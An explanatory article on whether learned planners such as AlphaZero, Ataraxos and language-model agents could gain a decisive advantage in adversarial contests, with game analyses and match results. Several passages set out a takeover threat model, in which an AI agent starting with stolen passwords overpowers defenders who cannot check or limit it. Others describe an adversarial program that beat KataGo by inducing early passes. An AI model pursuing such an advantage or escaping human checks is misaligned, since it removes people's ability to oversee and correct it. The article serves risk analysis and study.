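# Whether Learned Planning Gives AI Agents a Decisive Advantage in Adversarial Settings

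## What learned planning and decisive advantage mean

In artificial intelligence (AI), planning means choosing an action by working out its consequences. For decades, programmers wrote the judgement this requires into their programs by hand. Since the mid-2010s, the strongest programs have acquired more and more of that judgement through training, and some have beaten the best human players at Go, poker and other games of strategy. Armed forces are now testing related systems as planners for commanders and as opponents. Some writers on security conclude that a good enough planner would let its owner win real conflicts outright. Others fear that an AI system acting on its own could win outright against everybody.

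### Planning on a small board

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is large enough to show every part of a planner. Suppose that Crosses holds two opposite corners, Noughts holds the centre, and Noughts is to move:

```
X | . | .
. | O | .
. | . | X
```

A player with a little experience tends to choose one of the free corners, because a corner lies on three lines and an edge square on only two. This tendency is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy might give each of the two free corners 35 percent and each of the four edge squares 7.5 percent. The player also has some idea of how the game will turn out. A value estimate expresses that idea as a number from −1 (a certain loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a certain win). A player who is pleased to hold the centre might guess +0.2.

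Both numbers are produced without search, which means looking ahead through possible continuations at the moment of decision. If Noughts takes the top-right corner, it threatens to complete the diagonal, so Crosses must block at the bottom left. But the block gives Crosses three corners and two lines that each need only one more square. Noughts can block only one of them, and loses. The other corner loses in the same way. If Noughts takes an edge square instead, it threatens a line through the centre, Crosses has to block, and each move then forces the next until the board fills with no winner. So the corners are worth −1 and the edges 0, and a player who searches will choose an edge, although the policy favoured a corner.

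A planner is any system that chooses actions by comparing what they would lead to several steps ahead. This includes people, and decision tree search has become the main computational framework for modelling human planning, according to Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*.

A program can search noughts and crosses to the end of the game, but chess has about 10⁴⁷ possible positions, by the count in *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs. A chess program therefore has to stop its search part-way. It needs a value estimate for the positions where it stops and a rule for choosing which continuations to examine. Stockfish, the champion program of 2016, relied on hand-written knowledge for both, and valued a position by adding up weighted features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. *Mastering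 Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that replaces this knowledge with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. The network takes in a position and returns a probability for each move and a single value estimate. Both programs planned, but only AlphaZero did learned planning, in which the judgement of moves, positions or consequences comes from training.

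AlphaZero's training used no human games. The network started with random parameters, and the program improved by self-play, playing against copies of itself. Training then shifted the value estimates towards the games' actual results and the policy towards the moves that search had favoured. On the small board above, enough lost games would pull the value of the corner replies towards −1 and move the policy's 35% probabilities to the edges. After that, the program would avoid the trap with almost no search.

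### Opponents, hidden information and ratings

In an adversarial setting, another party chooses its actions to defeat the planner's. Planning a delivery route is not adversarial, because traffic may disrupt the route but no one is trying to defeat it. Chess is adversarial and also zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. War is adversarial but not strictly zero-sum, since both sides can end it worse off than they began.

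Chess also lacks hidden information, meaning facts that only one side knows. Stratego has a lot of it, because players can see where the enemy pieces stand but not their ranks. As Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* explains, a player who knows more private information than the opponent can often gain an advantage even with fewer pieces on the board.

Comparing planners takes a measure of strength, and the usual one is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters. It predicts the expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. In the official table of the International Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), the stronger player's expected score per game is 0.64 with a lead of 100 points, 0.76 with a lead of 200 and 0.92 with a lead of 400. An older handbook text, FIDE's *Some comments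 on the Rating system*, gives a formula that comes close to the table:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here P is the stronger player's expected score and D is the lead in points. The formula gives 0.64, 0.76 and 0.91.

An expected score does not determine how often the stronger player wins. A score of 0.76 could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in 100 games, or 52 wins and 48 draws. The predictions are also approximate. In *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, Milvang (2024) recalls that when he analysed 53,305 tournaments from 2010 to 2014, the results did not follow FIDE's table. FIDE has since compressed the whole rating scale.

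### From better to decisive

Three claims about a planner are easy to confuse: that it is better on average, that it wins a given contest almost every time, and that it has a decisive advantage.

An agent that is better on average may have only a small advantage. AlphaZero won 28 of its 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72, for a score of 0.64. That is the expected score in FIDE's table for a rating lead of just 100 points.

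Winning almost every time takes a much larger lead. The expected score in the table reaches 0.99 only at 620 points. A side's chance of winning a larger contest also depends on how many of its engagements it must win. If engagements are independent and cannot be drawn, a side that wins each with probability 0.64 has a more than 99% chance of winning a majority of 101, while a side that wins each with probability 0.92 has about a 43% chance of winning ten in a row.

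A decisive advantage is one large enough that its holder wins whatever the opponent can actually do. The holder need not be able to beat a perfect opponent, only those it could really meet, with the means and time they have. No rating, however high, can establish such an advantage, because ratings summarise results against opponents who accepted the usual rules and an even start. A serious opponent can look for the planner's blind spots, bring more forces, refuse to fight, or choose its moves at random. Someone who plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability will break even on average against any opponent. Weisiger (2025) applies the same logic to war in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* and concludes that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant portion of the time.

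In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. This is much more than a decisive advantage in one contest. A navy might be certain to win any battle for a particular strait and still lack a decisive strategic advantage, which requires prevailing over every rival in whatever kind of contest they choose to start.

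Whether a capability gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage also depends on the holder's circumstances. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, perhaps even safety from all existing and future attacks. An AI system that killed millions of people but was destroyed in the attempt would not have had a decisive strategic advantage.

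*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes an intermediate advantage for states, "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. It distinguishes this from a "strategic monopoly", which would upend the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to one state's will. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) counts the military advantage from AI far beyond human ability as decisive only if the AI undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly.

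### Two possible holders

The advantage could belong to a state that uses a planner against another state, or to an AI agent (a system that pursues a goal through its own actions) working against people who defend something. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion partly along this line. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to be able to neutralise its opponents' defences easily. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" expect humanity to lose control of such AI, and then to die out or lose power for good. The two groups largely agree about how fast and how far AI will develop, but disagree about whether its operators can keep it under control. Adherents of a looser "replacement doctrine" reject both outcomes. They expect AI to take over much of the work that people do now, but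 not to let one actor prevail over all the others.

A state that acquires a planner already has an army, money and territory, but its officers can refuse to carry out the plans, and a rival state may have a planner nearly as good. An AI agent starts with only the access people have given it or it can steal, perhaps a few accounts on a network, while the defenders own the machines and the power supply. However, the agent need not convince a sceptical commander before it acts on a plan. A modest edge in planning could therefore be worth a great deal to a strong state and almost nothing to an agent that starts with little, so evidence about one does not settle whether the other would gain a decisive advantage.

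The state's planner might also become the second kind of holder. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that advanced AI systems will likely have goals of their own, so building one to gain a decisive strategic advantage may be fundamentally flawed.

### The argument in six premises

Laid out in full, the case that learned planning gives a decisive advantage has six premises.

1. Learned planners out-plan people. The superiority has to lie in the choice of plans, not in quick reflexes or a steady aim. Scharre (2023), in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, lists both kinds of strength among AI agents that play games: superhuman speed and precision, but also coordination and well-calculated risk-taking. A program that wins by shooting faster does not support this premise. People must also have had a fair chance, with time to think and their usual tools, and the superiority must extend to settings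 with hidden information.

2. Opponents cannot cancel this superiority by finding the planner's flaws or by using a similar planner. Either the planner has no flaw that a determined opponent could find and use while the contest lasts, or its owner can repair flaws faster than opponents discover them. Rival planners must lag far enough behind for the difference to tell. The contest must also leave room for superior play to matter. Chess players believe that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, as Silver and colleagues note, and if so no planner can force a win against an opponent who is good enough to hold it.

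3. Better plans outweigh large disadvantages in resources. Most games start even and most conflicts do not. There has to be some rate at which foresight makes up for missing material, numbers or time, and it has to be high enough to cover the shortfall that the holder really faces. A state that is richer than its rival hardly needs this premise. An agent that starts with a few stolen passwords needs it badly.

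4. The superiority carries over from training to real contests. AlphaZero could practise on as many games as its designers liked because the rules of chess are complete and exact. War has no such rulebook, so a military planner has to train in a simulator, and the simulator will differ from the world in which the planner later acts. This difference is the simulator gap. It must be small in whatever respects decide the outcome, or else the planner must adapt quickly to what the simulator left out. Scharre, who thinks that strengths in games point to strengths in war, also warns that AI agents can struggle with small changes of rules. The premise requires that this brittleness disappear in systems built for real conflict, or that engineers can repair it in time.

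5. Winning engagements wins the larger contest. Battles or break-ins have to add up to the thing that the holder wanted in the first place. For that, the loser must be unable to replace its losses indefinitely or to move the conflict onto other ground, for instance by threatening nuclear retaliation. The population on the losing side must also do as the winner wishes once the fighting stops.

6. People cannot check or limit the planner without losing the advantage. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, describe the military version as a dilemma: commanders either act on recommendations that they do not fully understand, or reject them and risk defeat by an adversary who uses AI. For the premise to hold, judging a plan must be nearly as hard as devising it. Safeguards such as a delay, a second opinion or a ban on certain actions must cost more strength than the planner's edge can spare.

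An AI agent has a decisive advantage only if this last premise is true, because defenders who could limit the agent with little loss would do so and keep what they were defending. A state can beat its rival even if the premise is false, and would be better off if its officers could check every plan without any loss. For a state, the premise determines whether gaining the advantage requires commanders to follow plans they cannot judge.

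## How a learned planner works and how far it outplays people

The best evidence for premise 1, that learned planners out-plan people, comes from board games. AlphaZero (2017) and its successor MuZero (2019) are old systems, but later planners still use most of their parts. This section therefore explains how those parts work before turning to newer systems and their matches against people.

### Inside AlphaZero

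At each turn, AlphaZero grows a tree of possible continuations. The current position is the root, every legal move leads to a new position, and the opponent's replies branch out from there. The tree grows through simulations. In training, Silver and colleagues gave the program 800 simulations for each move, and every simulation goes through the same steps:

1. Starting at the root, the program follows one move, then one reply, then a reply to that, until it comes to a position it has not yet evaluated.
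2. The neural network supplies a value estimate and move probabilities for that position.
3. The program adds the position to the tree and carries the value estimate back along the path to the root. It flips the sign at each level, because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other. Each move on the path gains a visit and a new average value.

The hard part is choosing which moves to follow in step 1. A search that always followed the highest average would stick with whatever looked good early on, and a search that treated all moves alike would spend most of its time on bad ones. AlphaZero favours moves with a high average value, a high probability from the network and few visits so far. The usual formula for this compromise gives each move a score, and the search follows the move with the highest:

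score = Q + c · P · √N(parent) / (1 + N(move))

Q is the move's average value so far, and P is the probability the policy gives it. N(parent) is the number of visits to the position where the move is chosen, N(move) is the number of visits to the move itself, and the constant c sets how much the search explores.

Suppose c is 1.5 and the search has visited the current position 100 times, so the square root is 10. The favourite move has an average value of 0.50, a probability of 0.6 and 80 visits. Its score is 0.50 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 10 / 81, or 0.61. An alternative has an average value of 0.45, a probability of 0.1 and only 4 visits. Its score is 0.45 + 1.5 × 0.1 × 10 / 5, or 0.75, so the next simulation examines it. If its average stays at 0.45, five more visits lower its score to 0.60 and the search returns to the favourite. If those visits find a strong continuation, its average rises and the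 search stays with it.

After its simulations end, AlphaZero in match play chooses the move with the most visits. A move that still looks good after hundreds of visits is a safer choice than one with only three, whose high average might come from one bad estimate. Silver and colleagues also attribute part of AlphaZero's strength to averaging. Older chess programs pass a single best line back to the root, so one large error can determine the result, while errors in an average tend to cancel. AlphaZero won its match against Stockfish while examining about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish.

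Self-play supplies the training data. Every position from a finished game comes with the game's result, z, which is −1, 0 or +1, and with π, the share of the search's visits that each move received. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce this quantity, the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + k‖θ‖²

Here v is the network's value estimate, p is its list of move probabilities, and the last term, with a small constant k, discourages extreme parameters. In the noughts and crosses position of the previous section, the player of Noughts put the value at +0.2. If Noughts then takes a corner and loses, the first term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and training pulls the estimate down. The middle term similarly pulls the policy towards the search's visit shares. Suppose there are two legal moves, and the search gave 70% of its visits to one that the policy had rated at 10%. The term is then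 1.64, and it falls to its minimum of 0.61 as the policy's figure rises to 70%, so the next search starts from better estimates.

The chess version trained for nine hours on 44 million games, generated by 5,000 specialised chips, and overtook Stockfish after about four hours. It then played matches against programs rather than people. Human players had stopped being the standard of comparison in 1997, when Deep Blue, which combined an enormous search with hand-written rules for judging positions, beat the world champion. Machine planning could therefore already beat the best chess players without learning, and learning increased its lead.

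Go provides stronger evidence for learning. Hand-written Go programs never came near the best professionals. AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A successor trained without any human games beat that version 100 games to 0 after three days of self-play. These results apply only to ordinary play, because researchers later found that opponents can exploit flaws in strong Go programs.

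### MuZero and the learned model

AlphaZero learned how to judge positions, but it did not have to learn what a move does. Its programmers gave it the rules, and the search used them to work out the position after each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes MuZero, which learns this part too. It replaces the rules with three functions, all of them neural networks:

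- The representation function turns an observation, such as a picture of the board or of a video game screen, into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action and returns the next hidden state, along with any immediate reward.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value estimate, as AlphaZero's network does for a board.

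To plan, MuZero applies the representation function once, to the real situation. It then searches much as AlphaZero does, except that it calls the dynamics function for every step down the tree and uses no real board below the root. In training, it runs its model through the actions from stretches of games it has played, and adjusts all three functions until the predicted rewards, values and policies match what happened.

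The hidden state needs to carry only the information that matters for choosing well, so it doesn't have to look like the board. DeepMind (2020), which built both programs, compares this with knowing that an umbrella will keep you dry, which is more useful than modelling the pattern of raindrops. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman level at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and set a new record on a collection of Atari video games, where nobody had given a planner usable rules before.

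MuZero showed that a planner can work without being given the rules. It still had to learn its model from a huge number of games, played in the same environment where it would later be used.

### Why hidden information breaks this kind of search

AlphaZero and MuZero both attach one value to each position. In a game with hidden information, a position may not have one.

Suppose a Stratego player advances a hidden piece towards an enemy piece. The opponent can retreat, which loses 1 point whatever the hidden piece is, or stand and fight, which gains 1 point against a weak piece and loses 3 against a strong one. If half of the pieces this player advances are weak, the opponent loses 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 point on average by standing, the same as by retreating. If fewer than half are weak, the opponent should retreat, and advancing a weak piece gains the player 1 point. If more than half are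 weak, the opponent should stand, and the same bluff loses the player 1 point. The bluff's value therefore depends on what the player would have done if the piece had been strong.

Good play in such a game also has to be partly random, because a player who always makes the move with the highest value reveals which piece made it. A player can avoid this by using a mixed strategy, choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities so that the opponent cannot predict the choice.

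An ordinary search can choose an exploitable strategy even when its belief about the opponent is correct. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows this with a coin game. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins 1 point if both choose heads, 2 if both choose tails and nothing otherwise, and the second player loses what the first wins. The best strategy for each is to choose heads two-thirds of the time. If the first player searches on the correct assumption that the opponent does this, heads earns an average of 2/3 × 1 and tails earns 1/3 × 2, which is the same. Every strategy looks equally good, so the search may well return "always tails". An opponent who notices will switch to heads every time, and the first player will win nothing.

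Poker programs avoid this trap by simultaneously working out a strategy for every hand that either player might hold. The computation required grows with the number of possibilities. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible private hands and Stratego has more than 10³³ possible piece arrangements, according to Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*.

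For this reason, DeepMind's own Stratego program, DeepNash (2022), relied on a trained policy without search. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training it would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at 2025 prices. DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games on a website, but most of the site's strong players had left by then, and the remaining players did not know they were facing a program. At the 2023 world championship, where players did know, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it.

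### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos, the first program to beat the best human players at Stratego, and found a way to reintroduce search.

Ataraxos's training starts with regularised self-play. Plain self-play tends to cycle between strategies when information is hidden. A rock-paper-scissors program that plays too much rock will learn to beat itself with paper, then with scissors, then with rock again. Regularisation keeps play varied by penalising the program for straying from a reference policy. For Ataraxos's moves, that policy picks a movable piece at random, then a random legal move for it. Sokota and colleagues began with a strong penalty and large changes to the policy, then shrank both together as training went on. The program stayed weak if they relaxed the penalty too slowly, but if they relaxed it too fast, the program improved quickly at first, then lost the randomness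 in its play, learned little more, and often became easy to exploit.

One network learned to set up the 40 pieces and another learned to move them. The team then trained a belief network, which predicts the ranks of the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see. This training is possible because the true ranks are recorded when the program plays against itself.

In a match, Ataraxos chooses a move as follows:

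1. The belief network samples possible sets of ranks for the hidden enemy pieces, with the likelier ones coming up more often.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays on from these samples for up to 40 moves, using its move network for both sides, and averages the value estimates of the positions it reaches.
3. It treats these averages as if they had come from self-play and makes one more training update, for this decision only.
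4. It picks a move at random according to the updated probabilities.

The update in step 3 multiplies the network's probability for each move by e^(V/k), where V is the move's average value and k is the weight of a penalty for leaving the network's policy. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A second penalty, ten times weaker, has little effect. Ataraxos used a k of 0.02. If the network gave two moves equal probability and the search values one 0.02 higher than the other, their probabilities become 73% and 27%. A lead of 0.1 makes the better move nearly certain.

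In Sokota and colleagues' tests, search helped only when a penalty kept it close to the move network's policy, so that it took a small step instead of jumping to the best-looking move. The move network had an Elo rating of 2095 without search and 2218 with it, but removing the penalty lowered the rating with search to 1733. Without the penalty, the search fitted its choices to quirks of its own move network that other opponents did not share. The trained belief network also helped, since the rating with untrained beliefs was 2148. Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo is a flawed measure for Stratego because the game's high degree of randomness compresses the differences between players.

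### The match with Pim Niemeijer

Pim Niemeijer has won four Stratego world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. He played Ataraxos 20 times, winning 1 game, drawing 4 and losing 15. Counting each draw as half a win, Ataraxos scored 85%, which corresponds to a lead of about 300 rating points under the older FIDE formula. According to one of Niemeijer's rivals, the margins between top human players are very small.

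This match was fairer than most contests between people and programs, which often give the people little time or little reason to try. The games were spread over three weeks, so Niemeijer could rest and prepare. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He also knew that the program would not adapt to him, so any weakness he found would still be there in the next game. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for Ataraxos. Each player had 15 minutes for the game and 3 extra seconds per move, the usual setting on the site where they played, and Ataraxos needed only about 1.3 seconds per move. Quick reflexes don't help in Stratego, so the result is direct evidence about the quality of the plans.

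All 20 games were against one person, Niemeijer, and they were not independent because he kept changing his approach. At the 2025 world championship in August, the team let anyone at the event play the program, and it won 38 of 40 games and lost 2. These opponents were more varied than a single champion but weaker on average.

The team built a second version for Barrage Stratego, a variant with 8 pieces a side in which luck and bluffing matter more. It played four series of 50 games against three of the four top-ranked players and won all four series. In three of them it used only the policy network, without search, because the belief network was not ready when the games began. Under the definitions used here, the policy network alone is not a planner while it plays, because it does not compare the outcomes of its possible actions. Most of the superiority in these games came from judgement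 built up in training, and search added to it. Niemeijer, also the top-ranked Barrage player, was the only one to play against it both with and without search. The policy network alone scored 55% against him, and the version with search scored 67%, although he already knew its habits by then.

Players who faced Ataraxos said it made choices that people would avoid. It put strong pieces near the front and hid its flag in back corners that humans consider hard to defend. They thought some of its bluffs were too risky to try and its gambles arrogant. They rated it above people at long-term positional play and at defending when behind, and they had the eerie sense that it was always lucky. A mixed strategy with the right probabilities would probably give an opponent that impression.

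The computing for the final training run cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, a tiny fraction of the estimate for DeepNash. That figure excludes the researchers' time and earlier experiments. The low cost also depended on a purpose-built simulator that can update millions of boards per second, so Sokota and colleagues limit their conclusion to problems for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator.

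### Fog of War chess

*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro, a program with a different design that does almost all of its computation during the game. Obscuro has beaten the best human at Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their own pieces can move to and win by capturing the king.

Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, usually no more than a million. On each turn it samples a few hundred and builds a tree of continuations from them. It computes a strategy for each player that is close to the best reply to the other's, then alternates between refining these strategies and extending the tree until its time runs out. In principle the tree should also cover what the opponent might believe, what the opponent might believe about the program's beliefs,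 and so on, which can raise the number of relevant positions to 10¹⁸. To limit this number, Zhang and Sandholm drop a position once the player knows that the opponent knows that the player has ruled it out. This shortcut has no theoretical guarantee, but it works well in practice.

The value estimates came from Stockfish 14, an ordinary chess program that by then used a neural network. Its estimates were useful because Fog of War chess closely resembles ordinary chess, a shortcut that isn't available in Stratego. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced Stockfish's estimates with a crude count of pieces and visible squares, the full version scored 82% against the weakened one.

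Obscuro won 16 games and lost 4 against the top-ranked human player. It won 97 of 100 completed games against a wider group of players rated from 1450 to 2006. In all of these games, each player had three minutes plus two extra seconds per move, a fast pace that may suit a program better than a person. People seldom play this variant more slowly, so there is no human standard for slower games.

| Game | Human opponent | Program | Won | Lost | Drawn | Score |
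|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Pim Niemeijer | Ataraxos | 15 | 1 | 4 | 85% |
| Stratego | Visitors to the 2025 world championship | Ataraxos | 38 | 2 | 0 | 95% |
| Barrage Stratego | Axel Hangg (ranked 4th) | Ataraxos, no search | 29 | 17 | 4 | 62% |
| Barrage Stratego | Sébastien Crot (ranked 3rd) | Ataraxos, no search | 36 | 12 | 2 | 74% |
| Barrage Stratego | Pim Niemeijer (ranked 1st) | Ataraxos, no search | 26 | 21 | 3 | 55% |
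| Barrage Stratego | Pim Niemeijer (ranked 1st) | Ataraxos | 31 | 14 | 5 | 67% |
| Fog of War chess | Top-ranked player | Obscuro | 16 | 4 | 0 | 80% |
| Fog of War chess | Players rated 1450 to 2006 | Obscuro | 97 | 3 | 0 | 97% |

Premise 1 holds in these games, including those with hidden information, which were the harder test. But the best human players still won some games in every series, so although the programs were better on average, they were not certain to win any single game.

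More computing time doesn't necessarily raise the score by much either. Zhang and Sandholm played Obscuro against copies of itself that had half the time. The version with more time scored 56% when it had an eighth of a second against a sixteenth, but only 52% when it had 16 seconds against 8.

### Learned models and longer thinking

Ataraxos and Obscuro were both given the exact rules. *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) tries to extend MuZero's approach from games where players see the whole board to games with hidden information. Its program, LAMIR, learns a model of the game from complete records of play. Because an enormous number of situations may fit the public facts, LAMIR also learns to merge similar situations into a small, fixed number of groups, then searches the simplified game.

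LAMIR was tested on Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes without seeing each other's bids. Its opponent was trained with the method behind DeepNash and did not search. LAMIR won between 54% and 62% of games with 10 or 13 cards. With 15 cards, it won 80% under one way of grouping situations and 62% under another, so the choice of grouping matters a lot. LAMIR does not yet properly handle dice, shuffled cards or other chance events, and it has not played against people.

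Ataraxos makes a single update before each move, which limits how much it can gain from thinking longer. Kubicek and colleagues address this limit with programs that continue to train during the game, on the current situation, while a penalty keeps them close to the original policy. In Battleship, a program with this extra training won more than 80% of games against one without it. In the large games tested, all their variants also did better than a version of the single-update method, but none played against Ataraxos itself.

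The extra training had drawbacks too. In two small games where Kubicek and colleagues could compute exactly how much a perfect opponent would gain, some of their methods made the strongest starting strategies slightly worse. They also had to reset the network after every game, because what it learned in one situation made its play worse in others. So these planners can already improve a policy during a game, but they cannot yet carry that improvement into later games.

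### Agents built on language models

Unlike these programs, most AI agents now in use run on language models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. These agents plan by producing text, without a game tree or visit counts. The model writes out possible steps and their likely outcomes, drops the steps that seem to fail, uses a tool, for example to run a command on a computer, then reads the result and revises the plan. Developers train the models further on tasks whose results a computer can check, which makes the kinds of reasoning that led to success more likely.

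This still counts as learned planning in the sense used here, because the agent compares consequences and its judgement comes from training. Its great advantage over AlphaZero's descendants is that it applies to problems for which nobody has written rules or a simulator. Its weakness is that a written plan covers only the replies the model happens to generate, whereas a tree search can go through every legal reply to a move. An opponent may therefore find a reply that the plan leaves out.

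Language-model agents have improved quickly on tests that call for planning. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles without instructions, so an agent must work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of its environments. The best model at its release in March 2026 scored 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By September, OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects models to the test, and 99.9% with software that includes OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, according to the foundation's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Part of an agent's ability to plan therefore depends on the software around the model.

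METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software and related research. It then estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when the model succeeds at it half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025, though a correction in March lowered recent figures by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, and cautioned that measurements beyond 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks.

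The 16-hour figure measures how long a person needs for the task, not how far a model can plan ahead in a contest. Such a task may consist of many routine steps with feedback after each one. At that length, the model fails half of the tasks that skilled people were able to finish, so the figure does not show that the model is better than people. Most importantly, neither METR's tasks nor the puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 include an opponent trying to make the agent fail. Unlike a bug in a program, an opponent can move while the agent works, and will try to steer the contest towards the tasks that the agent gets wrong.

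## How opponents' errors and countermeasures set the size of the advantage

An opponent can shrink a planner's advantage by making fewer mistakes or by finding the planner's mistakes. Premise 2 is that opponents cannot do enough of either to cancel the advantage. When the two sides have exactly opposite interests, the limits of both effects can be calculated.

### The most a planner can gain

The game value is the average result of a two-player zero-sum game when both sides play perfectly. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has such a value if the players can randomize their choices. One player has a strategy that secures at least this result on average against any opponent, and the other has a strategy that concedes no more than that on average.

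Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of perfect play. It is the average amount, beyond the game value, that an opponent would gain by always making the best reply to the strategy. This opponent knows the whole strategy, including its probabilities, but not the outcome of each random choice.

Two limits follow. The planner cannot do better against an actual opponent than the best possible reply to that opponent, which earns the game value plus the opponent's exploitability. And no actual opponent can hurt the planner more than the best possible reply to the planner would, which costs it its own exploitability. Together:

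game value − planner's exploitability ≤ planner's average result ≤ game value + opponent's exploitability

If players take turns to move first, the rules favour neither of them, and two perfect players would each average 0.5 points per game. A player's exploitability is how far below 0.5 they would score against the strategy that does best against them. The maximum is 0.5, for a player who would lose every game to that strategy. AlphaZero averaged 0.64 against Stockfish, so Stockfish's exploitability was at least about 0.14. Ataraxos averaged 0.85 against Pim Niemeijer, which puts Niemeijer's exploitability at 0.35 or more, though 20 games allow only a rough estimate.

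The opponent's exploitability sets the upper limit on any planner's average score. Against an opponent with an exploitability of 0.05, no planner can average more than 0.55. A small edge can still add up over many games, but a planner can win almost every game only if its opponents play so badly that the best possible reply would win almost every game.

In some games, the best result a planner can guarantee itself is a loss. *Quixo Is Solved* (2020) lists several games whose values are known. Checkers is a draw, and Connect Four is a win for the player who moves first. A planner that moves second in Connect Four can therefore score only if its opponent makes a mistake. The value of Go is unknown, and *The future of chess* treats the value of chess as an open question too.

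The guarantee no longer holds with three or more parties. If three people divide a sum of money by majority vote, any two can agree to leave the third with nothing, however well the third one plans. Partners cause a similar problem, because a planner that controls only one of them can lose through the other's mistakes. In *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game, one player faces two others who cooperate without seeing each other's cards. Sokota and colleagues built a version of Ataraxos that beat the best earlier programs at this game, but they had it play both partners.

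The bound also fails when the parties share interests. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints to reach a joint score of up to 25. Sokota and colleagues' program averaged 24.65 in the two-player game when playing with a copy of itself. In this game, a partner's errors lower the planner's result instead of raising it. War is partly like this, because a blunder that starts a nuclear exchange hurts both sides.

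### The price of exploiting mistakes

Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors scores 1 point and a loss scores −1. An opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper wins half the rounds, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round. Always playing rock averages 0, and always playing scissors averages −0.25. Paper is therefore the best reply, and since the game value is 0, the opponent's exploitability is 0.25.

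Always playing paper earns nothing against someone who plays an even mix, and it loses every round to an opponent who notices and switches to scissors. Its exploitability is therefore 1, four times the original opponent's. A more cautious player might choose paper in 20% of rounds and play the even mix in the rest, which would earn 0.05 points a round and risk 0.2, the same ratio of gain to risk. Always playing paper gains points overall only if the opponent counters with scissors in fewer than one round in five and keeps to the old habit in the rest.

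A planner's designers must also choose whether to exploit an opponent's habits. Ataraxos did not adapt to Niemeijer's habits, so it gave up any gains from exploiting them, but he also could not mislead it by changing them. In rock-paper-scissors, this caution gains nothing, because choosing each move at random with equal probability breaks even on average against every opponent. It does gain an advantage in larger games, where many mistakes, such as leaving a valuable piece where the enemy can take it, hurt a player against any competent opponent.

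### How researchers beat superhuman Go programs

Self-play ought to remove a program's flaws, because each new version trains against the last one and profits from its mistakes. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learns much as AlphaZero does. The team trained a second program with the sole aim of beating it:

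1. The attacking program started with random parameters and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
2. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. This required a copy of KataGo that the team could run, but no access to the network's parameters.
3. It first faced an early, weak version of KataGo that did not search. Whenever it won often enough, the team moved it on to a stronger version, and later to versions that searched more.

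The first attack exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass, by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points. The attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After Wang and colleagues added a hand-written rule to stop KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games against it.

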